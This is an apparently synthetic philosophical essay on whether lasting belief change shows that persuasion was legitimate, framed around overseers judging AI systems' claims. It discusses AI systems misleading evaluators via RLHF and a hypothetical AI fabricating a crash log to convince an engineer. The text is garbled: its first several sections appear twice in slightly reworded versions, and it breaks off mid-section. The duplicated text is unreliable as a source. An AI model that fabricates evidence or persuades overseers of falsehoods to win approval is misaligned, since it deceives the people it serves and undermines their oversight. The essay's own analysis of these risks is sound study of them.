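# Does lasting belief change show that persuasion was legitimate?

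## What lasting belief change and legitimate persuasion mean

Persuasion is influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. Some of it works by giving people reasons, and some works by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement. Philosophers have long argued about where to draw the line between the two, while psychologists have measured how long the effects of persuasion last. Whether a change of mind lasts is a separate question from whether good reasons produced it, though the two are easy to confuse.

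Suppose an engineer at a software company reviews the work of an AI system. The system reports that an encryption library the company has relied on for years leaks part of its keys under heavy load. This surprises her, but she reads the system's two-page argument, accepts it and recommends replacing the library. A month later a colleague asks her about the library in passing, and she still believes it leaks keys.

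If she had agreed only because she was tired and wanted to close the ticket, her agreement probably would not have lasted a week. It lasted a month, so she probably did change her mind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that effects lasting months in its own experiments are hard to attribute to inattentive answers or a wish to please the researchers. She may have changed her mind because she followed the argument and found it sound, or because a fabricated crash log impressed her. The month favors the first explanation only if beliefs based on sound reasons last that long more often than beliefs based on fabricated logs (statisticians call this comparison a likelihood ratio), and we can't tell from the story whether they do.

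### Why AI oversight raises the question

Developers train many AI systems partly on human approval. People rate a system's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answers more likely. But a convincing wrong answer can earn as much reward as a convincing right one. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) warned that rewarding models for persuading readers could produce arguments that exploit weaknesses in people's vigilance.

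*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) provides some evidence that this happens. Training on an imperfect approval signal led a model to persuade evaluators even when it was wrong. The researchers then trained the model on whether its answers were correct and asked people to judge its answers to a sample of 160 questions. Correctness went up, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the model had learned to give correct answers but not to explain them, so its explanations convinced few people and evaluators tended to mark themselves unsure.

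An overseer can't discount whatever persuades her, because an honest system that has found something surprising also has to persuade somebody of it, and the library may really leak. She also can't rely much on her own sense of whether the system is deceiving her. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the factual claims in their conversations and found almost no correlation (r = 0.05) between the share of inaccurate claims and participants' feeling that their partner had "lied or made things up". Asking her again in a month is attractive by comparison, because it takes little effort and requires neither access to the system's workings nor a colleague who already knows the right answer.

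### Three senses of "legitimate"

People who call persuasion legitimate may mean that its conclusion was true, that the process respected the judgement of the person being persuaded, or that the method is truth-tracking. A truth-tracking method tends to move people towards true claims and away from false ones. In ordinary good cases all three hold, which is probably why people don't distinguish them.

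Persuasion can be illegitimate even when its conclusion is true. Suppose the library does leak, but the AI system could not reproduce the leak and so invented a crash log. The engineer ends up with a true belief, but the system has tricked her. Milder versions of this occur in experiments. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without safeguards argued against conspiracy theories. About 12% of its supporting claims were false, even though the great majority of the theories it argued against were indeed false.

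Respect for the person's judgement concerns how a belief is changed, and this sense of legitimacy matters most for the inference from lasting change. Legitimate persuasion in this sense means changing a belief by giving reasons that bear on its truth, without deceiving the person or bypassing their judgement. Definitions in the AI literature are similar. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) requires "relevant facts, sound reasons, or other forms of trustworthy evidence", and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) adds that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny.

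A process of this kind can still end in a false belief. Suppose the AI system ran its load test honestly and reported everything, but nobody knew that the test machine had an outdated copy of the library. The engineer checks the log, finds no problems and draws the wrong conclusion. The evidence was misleading, but the system presented it honestly, so nobody has wronged her.

Some cases are hard to classify under this definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* notes that people often characterise manipulation as influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion, which leaves open what it is. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that a popular test, whether the influence bypasses a person's rationality, misses some manipulation and also catches innocent influence. For example, we often believe what others tell us without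 any conscious reasoning, and hardly anyone would call that manipulation. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises the opposite worry, that a speaker can engage the listener's reasoning but supply false reasons. The ban on deception rules this out, and it should also rule out paltering, which is combining true statements to create a false impression. Costello and colleagues distinguish between the "local" truth of each claim and the "global" truth of the conclusion, and a fact-checker who looks only at single claims will miss the false impression. A speaker who hides an inconvenient fact to steer someone to a *true* conclusion is a harder case, though he too has made a decision that belonged to the listener.

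Truth-tracking differs from the other two senses because it is a property of a method over many uses, so a single conversation can't show whether a method has it. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) describes a method that clearly lacks it. People took an online quiz for a reward while a persuader, either a paid human or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for an answer that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Claude raised the quiz-takers' accuracy when it argued for right answers and lowered it when it argued for wrong ones. A participant whom Claude persuaded of a right answer therefore gained a true belief, but Claude could also have persuaded her of a false one.

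A method can also track the truth while ignoring the person's judgement. A system could check each claim carefully, speak only when it is right, and win agreement by flattery. The engineer would almost always end up with the correct view without knowing why it was correct.

### Persistence, resistance and responsiveness

"Lasting" also needs defining. *Persistence* is how much of a belief change remains after a delay in which nobody deliberately challenges it. The engineer's month shows persistence, because her colleague asked but didn't challenge her. *Resistance* is how well the changed belief withstands a direct challenge. *Responsiveness* is whether the belief changes when someone shows that the reasons for it are wrong or when better evidence arrives.

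Her belief about the library could have any mixture of these. Perhaps it has lasted only because she has hardly thought about it since. Then the first senior colleague to say "nonsense, half the industry uses that library" may change her mind in a minute, which would show that her belief was persistent but not very resistant. Or perhaps she has defended the recommendation in several meetings and staked some of her reputation on it. If the library's maintainers now show her that the crash log came from a different product and she finds a way to go on believing, her belief is persistent and resistant but unresponsive. A good engineer would keep her belief when the senior colleague objected without evidence, but change her mind when the maintainers showed her where the log came from. Whether resistance is good therefore depends on what the challenge contains.

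Eaton, Majka and Visser (2008) argued that "attitude strength", the usual name for whatever makes an attitude durable and influential, covers separable outcomes with different causes. These include persistence over time and resistance to change. If this is right, a researcher who finds one cannot assume the other.

Responsiveness can be measured without a delay. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, a misleading AI raised people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 14 points out of 100, and a correction in the same sitting lowered it by about 19, so those beliefs were responsive. The experiment does not show whether they would have persisted without the correction, because the researchers, for ethical reasons, gave it to everyone the AI had misled.

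### How researchers measure persistence

Hackenburg and colleagues used the standard design. British participants rated their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with an AI persuader, a human persuader, or, in the control group, an AI that chatted about something non-political. Everyone rated the stance again straight afterwards, and in September 2026 the researchers invited them back for another rating, five to ten months after the conversation. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so researchers can attribute a later difference between them to the conversations.

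*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, found that nearly all the experiments it reviewed measured opinion only right after exposure.

Where there is a follow-up, researchers can summarise it with a *retention ratio*: the effect at follow-up divided by the effect immediately after persuasion, both measured against the control group. Say two groups start out level. Just after the conversation the persuaded group averages 60 and the control group 50, an effect of 10 points. A month later the averages are 55 and 51, an effect of 4 points. Then

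$$\text{retention ratio} = \frac{55-51}{60-50} = \frac{4}{10} = 40\%.$$

Published estimates of how much of AI's persuasive effect lasts vary widely. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month, while MIT Sloan's *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* (2024) describes an effect on conspiracy beliefs that had not diminished after two months. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, a retained share they put at 14%.

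I would be wary of reading much into the exact figures, because a ratio of two uncertain numbers is more uncertain than it looks.

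## What lasting belief change and legitimate persuasion mean

Persuasion is influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. Some of it works by giving people reasons, and some by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement. Philosophers have long argued about where to draw the line between the two. Psychologists measure how long the effects of persuasion last. Those are different questions, though a lasting change of mind can look like a sign that good reasons produced it.

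Suppose an engineer at a software company reviews the work of an AI system. The system reports that an encryption library, which the company has relied on for years, leaks part of its keys under heavy load. This surprises her, but she reads the system's two-page argument, accepts it and recommends replacing the library. A month later, when a colleague asks about it in passing, she still believes the library leaks part of its keys.

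She probably did change her mind, because she still agreed a month later. If she had agreed only because she was tired and wanted to close the ticket, her agreement would probably not have lasted past that week. Similarly, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that effects lasting months in their experiments are hard to attribute to inattentive answers or a wish to please the researchers. She may have changed her mind because she followed the argument and found it sound, or because a fabricated crash log impressed her. The month helps to decide between these only if beliefs based on sound reasons survive a month more often than beliefs based on fabricated logs (statisticians call this comparison a likelihood ratio), and we can't tell from the story whether they do.

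### Why AI oversight raises the question

Developers train many AI systems partly on human ratings, which makes the systems more likely to give the kinds of answers people rate highly. A wrong answer can earn as much reward as a right one if it is equally convincing. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) warned that rewarding models for persuading readers could produce arguments that exploit weaknesses in people's vigilance.

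There is some evidence that this happens. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training on an imperfect approval signal led a model to persuade evaluators even when it was wrong. The researchers then trained the model on whether its answers were correct and asked people to judge a sample of 160 questions. Correctness went up, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the model had learned to give the right answer but not to explain it, so its explanations were generally unconvincing and evaluators tended to mark themselves unsure.

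An overseer therefore can't just discount whatever persuades her, because an honest system that has found something surprising also has to persuade people of it, and its claim that the library leaks may be true. She also can't rely much on her own sense of whether the system is deceiving her. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the factual claims in their conversations and found almost no correlation (r = 0.05) between the share of inaccurate claims and participants' feeling that their partner had "lied or made things up". Asking her again in a month whether she still believes the claim is attractive by comparison, because it takes little effort and doesn't require access to the system's workings or a colleague who already knows the right answer.

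### Three senses of "legitimate"

Calling persuasion legitimate can mean that its conclusion was true, that the process respected the person's judgement, or that the method is truth-tracking, meaning it tends to move people towards a claim when the claim is true and away from it when it is false. All three hold in ordinary cases of good persuasion, which is probably why people treat them as the same thing.

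Persuasion can be illegitimate even when its conclusion is true. Suppose the library does leak, but the AI system could not reproduce the leak and so invented a crash log. The engineer ends up with a true belief, but the system has tricked her. Milder versions of this occur in real experiments. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without safeguards argue against conspiracy theories. The great majority of the theories were false, so the model was usually arguing for a true conclusion, but about 12% of its supporting claims were false.

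For judging whether lasting change shows legitimacy, the most important sense of legitimacy is respect for the person's judgement, which concerns how the belief was changed. In this sense, legitimate persuasion means changing a belief by giving reasons that bear on its truth, without deceiving the person or bypassing their judgement. Definitions in the AI literature are similar. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) requires "relevant facts, sound reasons, or other forms of trustworthy evidence", and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) adds that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny.

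A process of this kind can still end in a false belief. Suppose the AI system ran its load test honestly and reported everything, but nobody knew that the test machine had an outdated copy of the library. The engineer checks the log, finds it in order and draws the wrong conclusion. Nobody has wronged her, because the system reported the misleading evidence honestly.

Some cases are hard to classify under this definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* notes that people often characterise manipulation as influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion, which leaves open what it is. A popular answer is that manipulation bypasses a person's rationality, but *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that this test misses some manipulation and also catches innocent influence. For example, we often believe other people's testimony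 without any conscious reasoning, and hardly anyone would call that manipulation. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises the opposite worry about a speaker who engages the listener's reasoning but supplies false reasons. The ban on deception excludes that speaker. It should also exclude one who palters, which means combining true statements to create a false impression. Costello and colleagues distinguish between the "local" truth of each claim and the "global" truth of the conclusion, and a fact-checker who looks only at single claims will not notice when the two differ. A speaker who hides an inconvenient fact to steer someone to a *true* conclusion is a harder case, though he too has made a decision that belonged to the listener.

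Truth-tracking is a property of a method over many uses, so nobody can judge it from a single conversation. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) describes a method that clearly doesn't track the truth. People took an online quiz for a reward while a persuader argued for an answer that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The persuader was either a human with an incentive to succeed or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude raised the quiz-takers' accuracy when it argued for right answers and lowered it when it argued for wrong ones. So even when Claude persuaded a participant of a right answer, it could have persuaded her of a wrong one.

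A method can also reliably lead people to true beliefs while bypassing their judgement. A system might check each claim carefully, speak only when it is right, and win agreement by flattery. The engineer would then almost always end up with the correct view but would not know why it was correct.

### Persistence, resistance and responsiveness

"Lasting" is ambiguous too. *Persistence* is how much of a belief change remains after a delay in which nobody deliberately challenges it. The engineer's month is an example of persistence, because her colleague only asked and didn't challenge her belief. *Resistance* is how well the changed belief withstands a direct challenge. *Responsiveness* is whether the belief changes when someone shows that the reasons for it are wrong or when better evidence arrives.

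Her belief about the library could combine these in several ways. If she has hardly thought about it since, and it has lasted because nothing challenged it, the first senior colleague to say "nonsense, half the industry uses that library" may change her mind in a minute. Her belief is then persistent but has very little resistance. Or she may have defended the recommendation in several meetings and staked some of her reputation on it. If she still believes it after the library's maintainers show her that the crash log came from a different product, her belief is persistent and resistant but unresponsive. Whether resistance is good or bad depends on what the challenge contains. A good engineer would keep her belief when the senior colleague dismisses it without evidence, but give it up when the maintainers show her where the log came from.

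The psychologists Eaton, Majka and Visser (2008) argued that "attitude strength" is an umbrella term for separable outcomes with different causes. They count persistence over time and resistance to change among the qualities of strong attitudes. If they are right, a researcher who finds that an attitude has persisted cannot assume that it will resist change, or the reverse.

Responsiveness can be tested in a single sitting. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, a misleading AI raised people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 14 points out of 100, and a correction in the same sitting lowered it by about 19, so these beliefs were responsive. Nobody knows whether they would have persisted without the correction, because everyone in that group received it before leaving.

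### How researchers measure persistence

Hackenburg and colleagues used the standard design. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy stance from 0 to 100, then were randomly assigned to a text conversation with an AI persuader, a human persuader, or, as a control, an AI that chatted about something non-political. Everyone rated the stance again straight afterwards, and in September 2026 the researchers invited them back for another rating, five to ten months after the conversation. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so researchers can attribute later differences between them to the conversations.

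*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, found that nearly all experiments measured opinion only right after exposure.

Where there is a follow-up, researchers can summarise it with a *retention ratio*: the effect at follow-up divided by the effect immediately after persuasion, both measured against the control group. Say two groups start out level. Just after the conversation the persuaded group averages 60 and the control group 50, an effect of 10 points. A month later the averages are 55 and 51, an effect of 4 points. Then

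$$\text{retention ratio} = \frac{55-51}{60-50} = \frac{4}{10} = 40\%.$$

Published estimates of how much of a persuasive effect lasts vary widely. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month, while MIT Sloan's *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* (2024) reports that an effect on conspiracy beliefs had not diminished after two months. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they put the retained share at 14%.

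These figures are imprecise because each is a ratio of two uncertain numbers. The 95% confidence interval around that 1.9 runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, so the retained share could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 26%. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a study of 400 people, gives a ratio of 1.02 after 14 days, which would mean the full effect lasted, but its interval for the change between the two measurements also allows for a loss of about half the effect. Each ratio is also an average across people, so a value of 40% may mean that everyone kept 40% of the change, or that 40% of people kept all of it and the rest kept none.

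The control group matters because opinions drift even without persuasion. A common cause is regression to the mean, in which people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), control participants whose ratings started high gave lower ratings over a follow-up of more than two weeks, while participants whose ratings the chatbot had lowered stayed at about the same level. Without the control group, the researchers would have attributed the whole lasting drop to the chatbot, though part of it would probably have happened anyway.

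Changes in the control group's beliefs can also make persuasion look less lasting than it was. In *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment by Corbett and Tangen in which an AI corrected people's misconceptions about psychology. Just afterwards, belief in the misconception was 36.6 points lower in the corrected group than in a group that had a neutral chat. Two months later the gap was 20.8 points, a retention ratio of 57%. Of the nearly 16 points by which the gap shrank, 6 came from corrected people slipping back towards the misconception. The other 10 or so, about 62% of the shrinkage, came from the neutral group, whose belief had fallen without any correction. The ratio still measures how much of the conversation's effect remained after two months, but it is a poor measure of how far people relapsed.

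A follow-up can also overstate persistence if the people who have returned to their old opinion are the ones who ignore the invitation. In the Corbett and Tangen experiment, 88% of the corrected group answered after two months, against 80% of the neutral group. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues tested how much this could matter by assuming that the missing neutral participants held the misconception 30 points more strongly than their model predicted. The neutral group's share of the shrinkage then fell from 62% to 39%, or to just over half when they kept the assumed answers within the 0–100 scale. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with 2,782 of roughly 4,000 people and found similar return rates after AI and human persuasion. This supports their comparison of AI with human persuaders more directly than the 14% figure, which also depends on the control group.

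No one can compare the engineer with a version of her who never read the argument, and a ratio from an experiment describes the average of many people. Anyone who wants to infer from her month how the system persuaded her has to rely on what generally happens to beliefs that people acquire through good reasons and through bad ones.

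## The argument that legitimate persuasion lasts longer

Many people assume that beliefs based on good reasons outlast beliefs based on deception or pressure, and the argument for the assumption goes roughly like this:

1. When someone understands the reasons for a claim, those reasons go on supporting her belief after the conversation ends.
2. Illegitimate influence relies on props that fade, such as a good mood, social pressure, fluent prose or the persuader's presence.
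3. The resulting difference in how often beliefs last is large enough to be informative.

If all of this is true, a change of belief that lasts is evidence that the persuasion was legitimate.

Suppose the AI system explained that under heavy load the library reuses memory before wiping it, so fragments of old keys end up in outgoing messages. If the engineer understood this, she can go through the explanation again a month later and find each step as convincing as she did the first time. If she agreed because the report was beautifully written and the system had just saved her an afternoon's work, then a month later her good mood will have passed, she will have forgotten the prose, and she will have no reasoning to go back to.

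The argument's conclusion is only that lasting belief change is *evidence* of legitimate persuasion. People forget many sound arguments, and some tricks work for years, but individual cases like these don't refute that conclusion. The argument fails if tricks produce lasting change about as often as sound arguments do.

### Plato, Peirce and Williamson on stable belief

The idea that reasons hold beliefs in place is at least as old as Plato. In W. R. M. Lamb's 1924 translation of the *Meno*, Socrates says that a man who has the right opinion about the road to Larisa, but has never travelled it, will guide others there as well as a man who knows the way. Meno then wonders why anyone prizes knowledge above right opinion. Socrates compares true opinions to the statues of the legendary sculptor Daedalus, which ran away unless their owner fastened them. True opinions do good while they stay, but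 "they do not care to stay for long" until someone fastens them with "causal reasoning". Haslanger's *Text Analysis Presentation*, a handout for a philosophy course at MIT, uses a translation with a plainer phrase for what ties the opinions down, "an account of the reason why".

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value*, a person who has such an account is more likely to remember what she believes, and has a reason to go on believing it if she later comes across a reason for doubt. Only the help with memory bears directly on the engineer's quiet month, since having an answer to doubts is closer to resistance.

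But Socrates was comparing knowledge with *true* opinion, and an overseer has to worry about false opinions too. A false belief can also come with an account of the reason why. The engineer can retrace the fabricated crash log's story about memory and load as easily as a true one, and the comparison with the statues gives no reason why that story should hold her belief less firmly. Socrates also says that he is only conjecturing about how opinions become stable, and that he knows only that knowledge and right opinion are different.

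The American philosopher Charles Peirce argued in *The Fixation of Belief* (1877) that the whole purpose of inquiry is to reach stable belief. In his view, doubt is uncomfortable and we inquire to escape it, so a firm belief satisfies us whether or not it is true. He then compared four methods of settling belief by asking which can keep it settled.

Someone who uses the method of tenacity picks a belief, repeats it to himself and avoids whatever might disturb it. Peirce recalled a friend who begged him not to read a certain newspaper in case it changed his mind about free trade. He thought this method fails in practice because people live among others who disagree with them and eventually realize that those opinions may be as good as their own. Under the method of authority, an institution teaches the correct doctrine, keeps people ignorant of reasons to think otherwise and punishes dissent.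 This method lasts much longer, but eventually some people notice that other countries and other ages believed different things, and that they hold their own views only because of how they were brought up. The a priori method is to believe whatever seems "agreeable to reason", as Peirce thought metaphysicians do, and it makes belief a matter of taste, which changes with fashion. He concluded that only the method of science ties belief to an "external permanency", something our thinking does not affect, so that everyone who investigates for long enough should reach the same conclusion.

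Peirce's account seems to support the argument, since he held that science, the one method guided by the facts, also settles belief best. But he was thinking of communities over centuries. He wrote that creeds upheld by authority change so slowly that one person's belief "remains sensibly fixed" for a lifetime. If he was right, researchers who followed a believer for a month, or even thirty years, could not use the belief's persistence to tell whether it came from authority or science.

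In Peirce's account, a belief also gives way only when its holder discovers that something "extraneous to the facts" produced it, and the engineer has discovered nothing about the crash log. Even discovery may not be enough. Peirce admitted that habit sometimes makes people keep old beliefs when they could see that those beliefs have no sound basis. Psychologists now study this as belief perseverance.

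Timothy Williamson's *Knowledge and its Limits* (2000) turns Plato's comparison into a claim about probability. For a person whose cognitive faculties are in good order,

$$P(\text{believes it tomorrow} \mid \text{knows it today}) > P(\text{believes it tomorrow} \mid \text{merely believes it truly today}).$$

Williamson's reasons concern evidence that turns up later. A true belief that falls short of knowledge can rest on a false one. For example, someone might correctly believe that Exeter is in the south west of England only because she thinks it is in Cornwall. When she learns that it isn't, she loses her reason for the true belief. Or she might live somewhere full of misleading evidence against her belief and could come across it any day. Knowledge can't rest on a false belief in this way. Williamson also thinks it is less exposed to misleading evidence, though he allows that later evidence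 can sometimes undermine knowledge too.

The argument about legitimate persuasion needs a slightly different claim from Williamson's. He says people lose mere true beliefs because new evidence arrives, whereas persistence means that a belief survives a delay without deliberate challenges. The engineer will encounter some evidence in an ordinary month anyway, but if there is little, the advantage of knowledge will make little difference. The argument would then be stronger if people simply forgot mere beliefs sooner than knowledge, but the philosopher Bernard Williams thought that claim very dubious. Working out a geometrical proof probably does help someone remember the theorem, but drilling works too.

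Williamson included the condition about cognitive faculties because profoundly dogmatic beliefs, which no evidence changes, may last even longer than knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a faculty can be in good order without aiming at truth. For example, a mechanism that made its owner strongly believe a predator was near after any sudden noise would usually be wrong, but it would arguably be working as it should because it would keep its owner alive. In practice, an overseer can't assume that the condition holds, because she is trying to find out, among other things, whether the system has interfered with the engineer's judgement.

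### The elaboration likelihood model

The elaboration likelihood model, a psychological theory that Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, makes a direct prediction about how long attitude change lasts. It describes two routes by which a message can change people's attitudes, which differ in "elaboration", or how much thought people give to the message's content. On the central route, they weigh the arguments, ask questions and look for objections. On the peripheral route, they pay little attention to the arguments and rely on cues, such as whether the speaker seems to be an expert.

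The route the engineer takes depends on her motivation and ability to think about the message. If her own product relies on the library and she has a free afternoon, she will probably think the message through. If this is her fortieth ticket of the day, she may check that the report looks professional and approve it.

The model predicts that the central route produces larger and longer-lasting changes in attitude. A common explanation is that thinking about a message connects the new attitude to other things the person knows, which gives her several ways of arriving at it again. An attitude that depends on a cue has little to support it once she forgets the cue. Forgetting can also help the persuader if the cue was a reason to distrust the message, as research on the sleeper effect describes. The common explanation is close to the claims that understood reasons continue to support a belief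 and that props fade.

The model has been hard to test because it is difficult to make people think more about a message without changing something else. A hired human debater, for instance, also introduces a tone of voice and some social pressure. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) avoided much of this in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* by using GPT-4 as the persuader. They ran two online experiments with about 3,700 Americans, one on immigration and one on teaching controversial topics in schools. GPT-4 always argued against the participant's existing position.

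Some participants read a single generic message, and others read one that GPT-4 had tailored to their personal characteristics and politics. A third group had a six-turn conversation in which the model argued with them directly. A fourth had a six-turn "motivational interview", a therapy technique in which the interviewer offers no arguments and asks questions that help people find their own reasons to change. The researchers predicted that the generic message would have the smallest effect and the motivational interview the largest, partly because they expected interaction to produce more elaboration.

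Arguing back and forth with GPT-4 changed attitudes about as much as reading one generic paragraph. The messages and conversations generally moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points compared with the control groups. The motivational interview was often the least effective, and it had no clear effect on attitudes about immigration. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of around 1.5 to 2 points, so any advantage from interaction was probably small. The researchers also compared summaries of the arguments in each condition and found that their content overlapped heavily, so the conversations probably didn't lose an advantage by using worse arguments.

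However, these results provide little evidence about persistence. Argyle and colleagues measured attitudes before and after the persuasion in the same survey, so they tested whether interaction makes the immediate change larger, not whether it makes the change last. The model could still be right about persistence even if it is wrong about the size of the immediate change. In *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, a news report on the experiments, Petrova (2026) calls the findings "immediate" and notes that elaboration may work much better over months or years.

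It is also unclear how much extra thinking six turns with a chatbot produced. People can type short replies in a paid survey without thinking hard, and someone who reads a single good paragraph may think about it a lot. Argyle and colleagues suggest that elaboration may need more internal motivation than an experiment like theirs can supply. An engineer who will have to defend her recommendation to her manager has more of that motivation than most survey participants do.

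### Careful thinking and truth

Even if later experiments confirm that carefully processed attitudes last longer, it wouldn't follow that lasting attitudes are more likely to be correct, because careful processing doesn't necessarily lead people toward true beliefs.

In experiments by Argyle and colleagues, GPT-4 gave liberal arguments to people with conservative views on immigration and conservative arguments to people with liberal views. On average, participants moved towards the side the model argued for. Two people could therefore both read carefully and move in opposite directions because they started with different views. A method that pushes each person away from her starting point does so regardless of which view is true, however much thought she gives the arguments.

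Thinking more can also make people less likely to accept a true claim. When information contradicts a firm belief, people often look for counterarguments to protect the belief, and Argyle and colleagues note that high elaboration can strengthen this tendency. In Petty and Cacioppo's experiments, a strong argument was one that prompted mostly favourable thoughts when people considered it. The argument did not have to be sound, and a well-made fabrication can also prompt favourable thoughts.

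The engineer might go through the fabricated crash log line by line, compare the timestamps and find no inconsistencies. If the model is right, this careful elaboration makes her false belief more likely to last.

The peripheral route isn't always illegitimate either. An engineer who accepts a report because the same system has been right about the last thirty bugs is relying on a cue, but a perfectly sensible one. The two distinctions therefore cut across each other:

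| | Legitimate | Illegitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Central route | She works through the log of an honest load test | She works through a fabricated crash log |
| Peripheral route | She trusts the system's good record on similar bugs | She agrees because the system flatters her |

The model predicts that beliefs in the top row will outlast those in the bottom row. The argument works only if beliefs in the left column outlast those in the right. Both orderings favor the same belief when we compare an honest load test with flattery, and the argument probably appeals to people mostly because they imagine that case. The orderings can conflict when the engineer accepts an honest system's claim without checking it but studies a dishonest system's evidence closely.

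### The argument in Bayesian form

Bayes' theorem shows how large the difference between the two rates has to be. Written in odds, it is

$$\underbrace{\frac{P(\text{legitimate}\mid\text{lasts})}{P(\text{illegitimate}\mid\text{lasts})}}_{\text{posterior odds}}=\underbrace{\frac{P(\text{legitimate})}{P(\text{illegitimate})}}_{\text{prior odds}}\times\underbrace{\frac{P(\text{lasts}\mid\text{legitimate})}{P(\text{lasts}\mid\text{illegitimate})}}_{\text{likelihood ratio}}.$$

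The prior odds are the overseer's odds, before the follow-up, that the persuasion was legitimate, given that the engineer changed her mind. The likelihood ratio is the probability that a legitimate change lasts divided by the probability that an illegitimate one does.

In an invented example, an AI system persuades 200 people, 100 legitimately and 100 illegitimately. After a month, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second still hold the new belief. Of the 100 people who still hold it, 60 were persuaded legitimately, so if a person's belief lasted, the probability that the persuasion was legitimate rises from 50% to 60%. Of the 100 whose belief faded, 40 were persuaded legitimately, so fading lowers the probability to 40%.

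Even with a gap of 20 percentage points between the two rates, the overseer is wrong about four lasting changes in ten if she treats them all as legitimate. If both rates are the same, whether 60% or 5%, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the fact that a change lasted the month doesn't affect the odds that it was legitimate. If illegitimate changes last more often, lasting change is evidence against legitimacy.

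The size of the gap isn't enough to show how informative the follow-up is, because the rates themselves matter too. With even prior odds:

| Legitimate changes that last | Illegitimate changes that last | Probability of legitimacy if the change lasts | Probability of legitimacy if it fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| 20% | 5% | 80% | 46% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
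| 40% | 60% | 40% | 60% |

When nearly every change lasts, as in the second row, a lasting change is very weak evidence that the persuasion was legitimate, but a fading one is fairly strong evidence that it wasn't. When few changes last, as in the third row, a lasting change is more informative than a fading one. Published retention ratios can't simply go into the first two columns, because they are averages and these columns count individual changes.

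The overseer's starting confidence also matters. Suppose she was already 90% confident that the system was honest. With rates of 60% and 40%, lasting change raises her confidence to about 93%, and fading lowers it only to about 86%. If she started at 10%, lasting change would raise it to about 14%. Someone with good grounds for suspecting the system should still suspect it after a month, even though the engineer's new belief has lasted.

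Asking the engineer every month wouldn't tell her much more either. Five independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise her confidence from 50% to about 88%. But five monthly answers from one engineer are far from independent, because someone who still believes the claim in April will probably believe it in May for the same reason, good or bad.

A more serious difficulty is that "illegitimate" covers several methods, and they may fade at very different rates. Imagine that half of all illegitimate changes come from flattery and half from fabricated evidence, and that 20% of the changes due to flattery last a month against 60% of those due to fabrication. Then

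$$P(\text{lasts}\mid\text{illegitimate}) = 0.5\times 20\% + 0.5\times 60\% = 40\%,$$

which is the figure in the illustration. But suppose the overseer has read the conversation and found no flattery in it. The only illegitimate method left is fabrication, whose effects last exactly as often as legitimate ones in this example, so the likelihood ratio drops from 1.5 to 1. All of the value of the follow-up came from its ability to catch flattery, which she could see for herself by reading the conversation.

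The props in the original argument (mood, pressure, fluency and the persuader's presence) might all fade, but the argument leaves out false evidence. The engineer can remember an invented crash log just as she can remember a real one. Experiments would have to show how often beliefs produced by deception last, but the argument gives no reason to expect them to fade.

Using the test could also make this problem worse. If a developer rewarded a system for approval that lasted a month, training would tend to remove flattery that wears off and keep any fabrications that don't. The rates researchers measured before training would no longer apply.

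### The indoctrination objection

Illegitimate persuasion might last as long as legitimate persuasion, but philosophers of education have a more basic reason to doubt that lasting belief change shows legitimacy. Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena, for example, treat belief that evidence cannot shift as a mark of indoctrination. Indoctrination is a standard example of illegitimate influence, and if it succeeds, the beliefs it produces are very durable.

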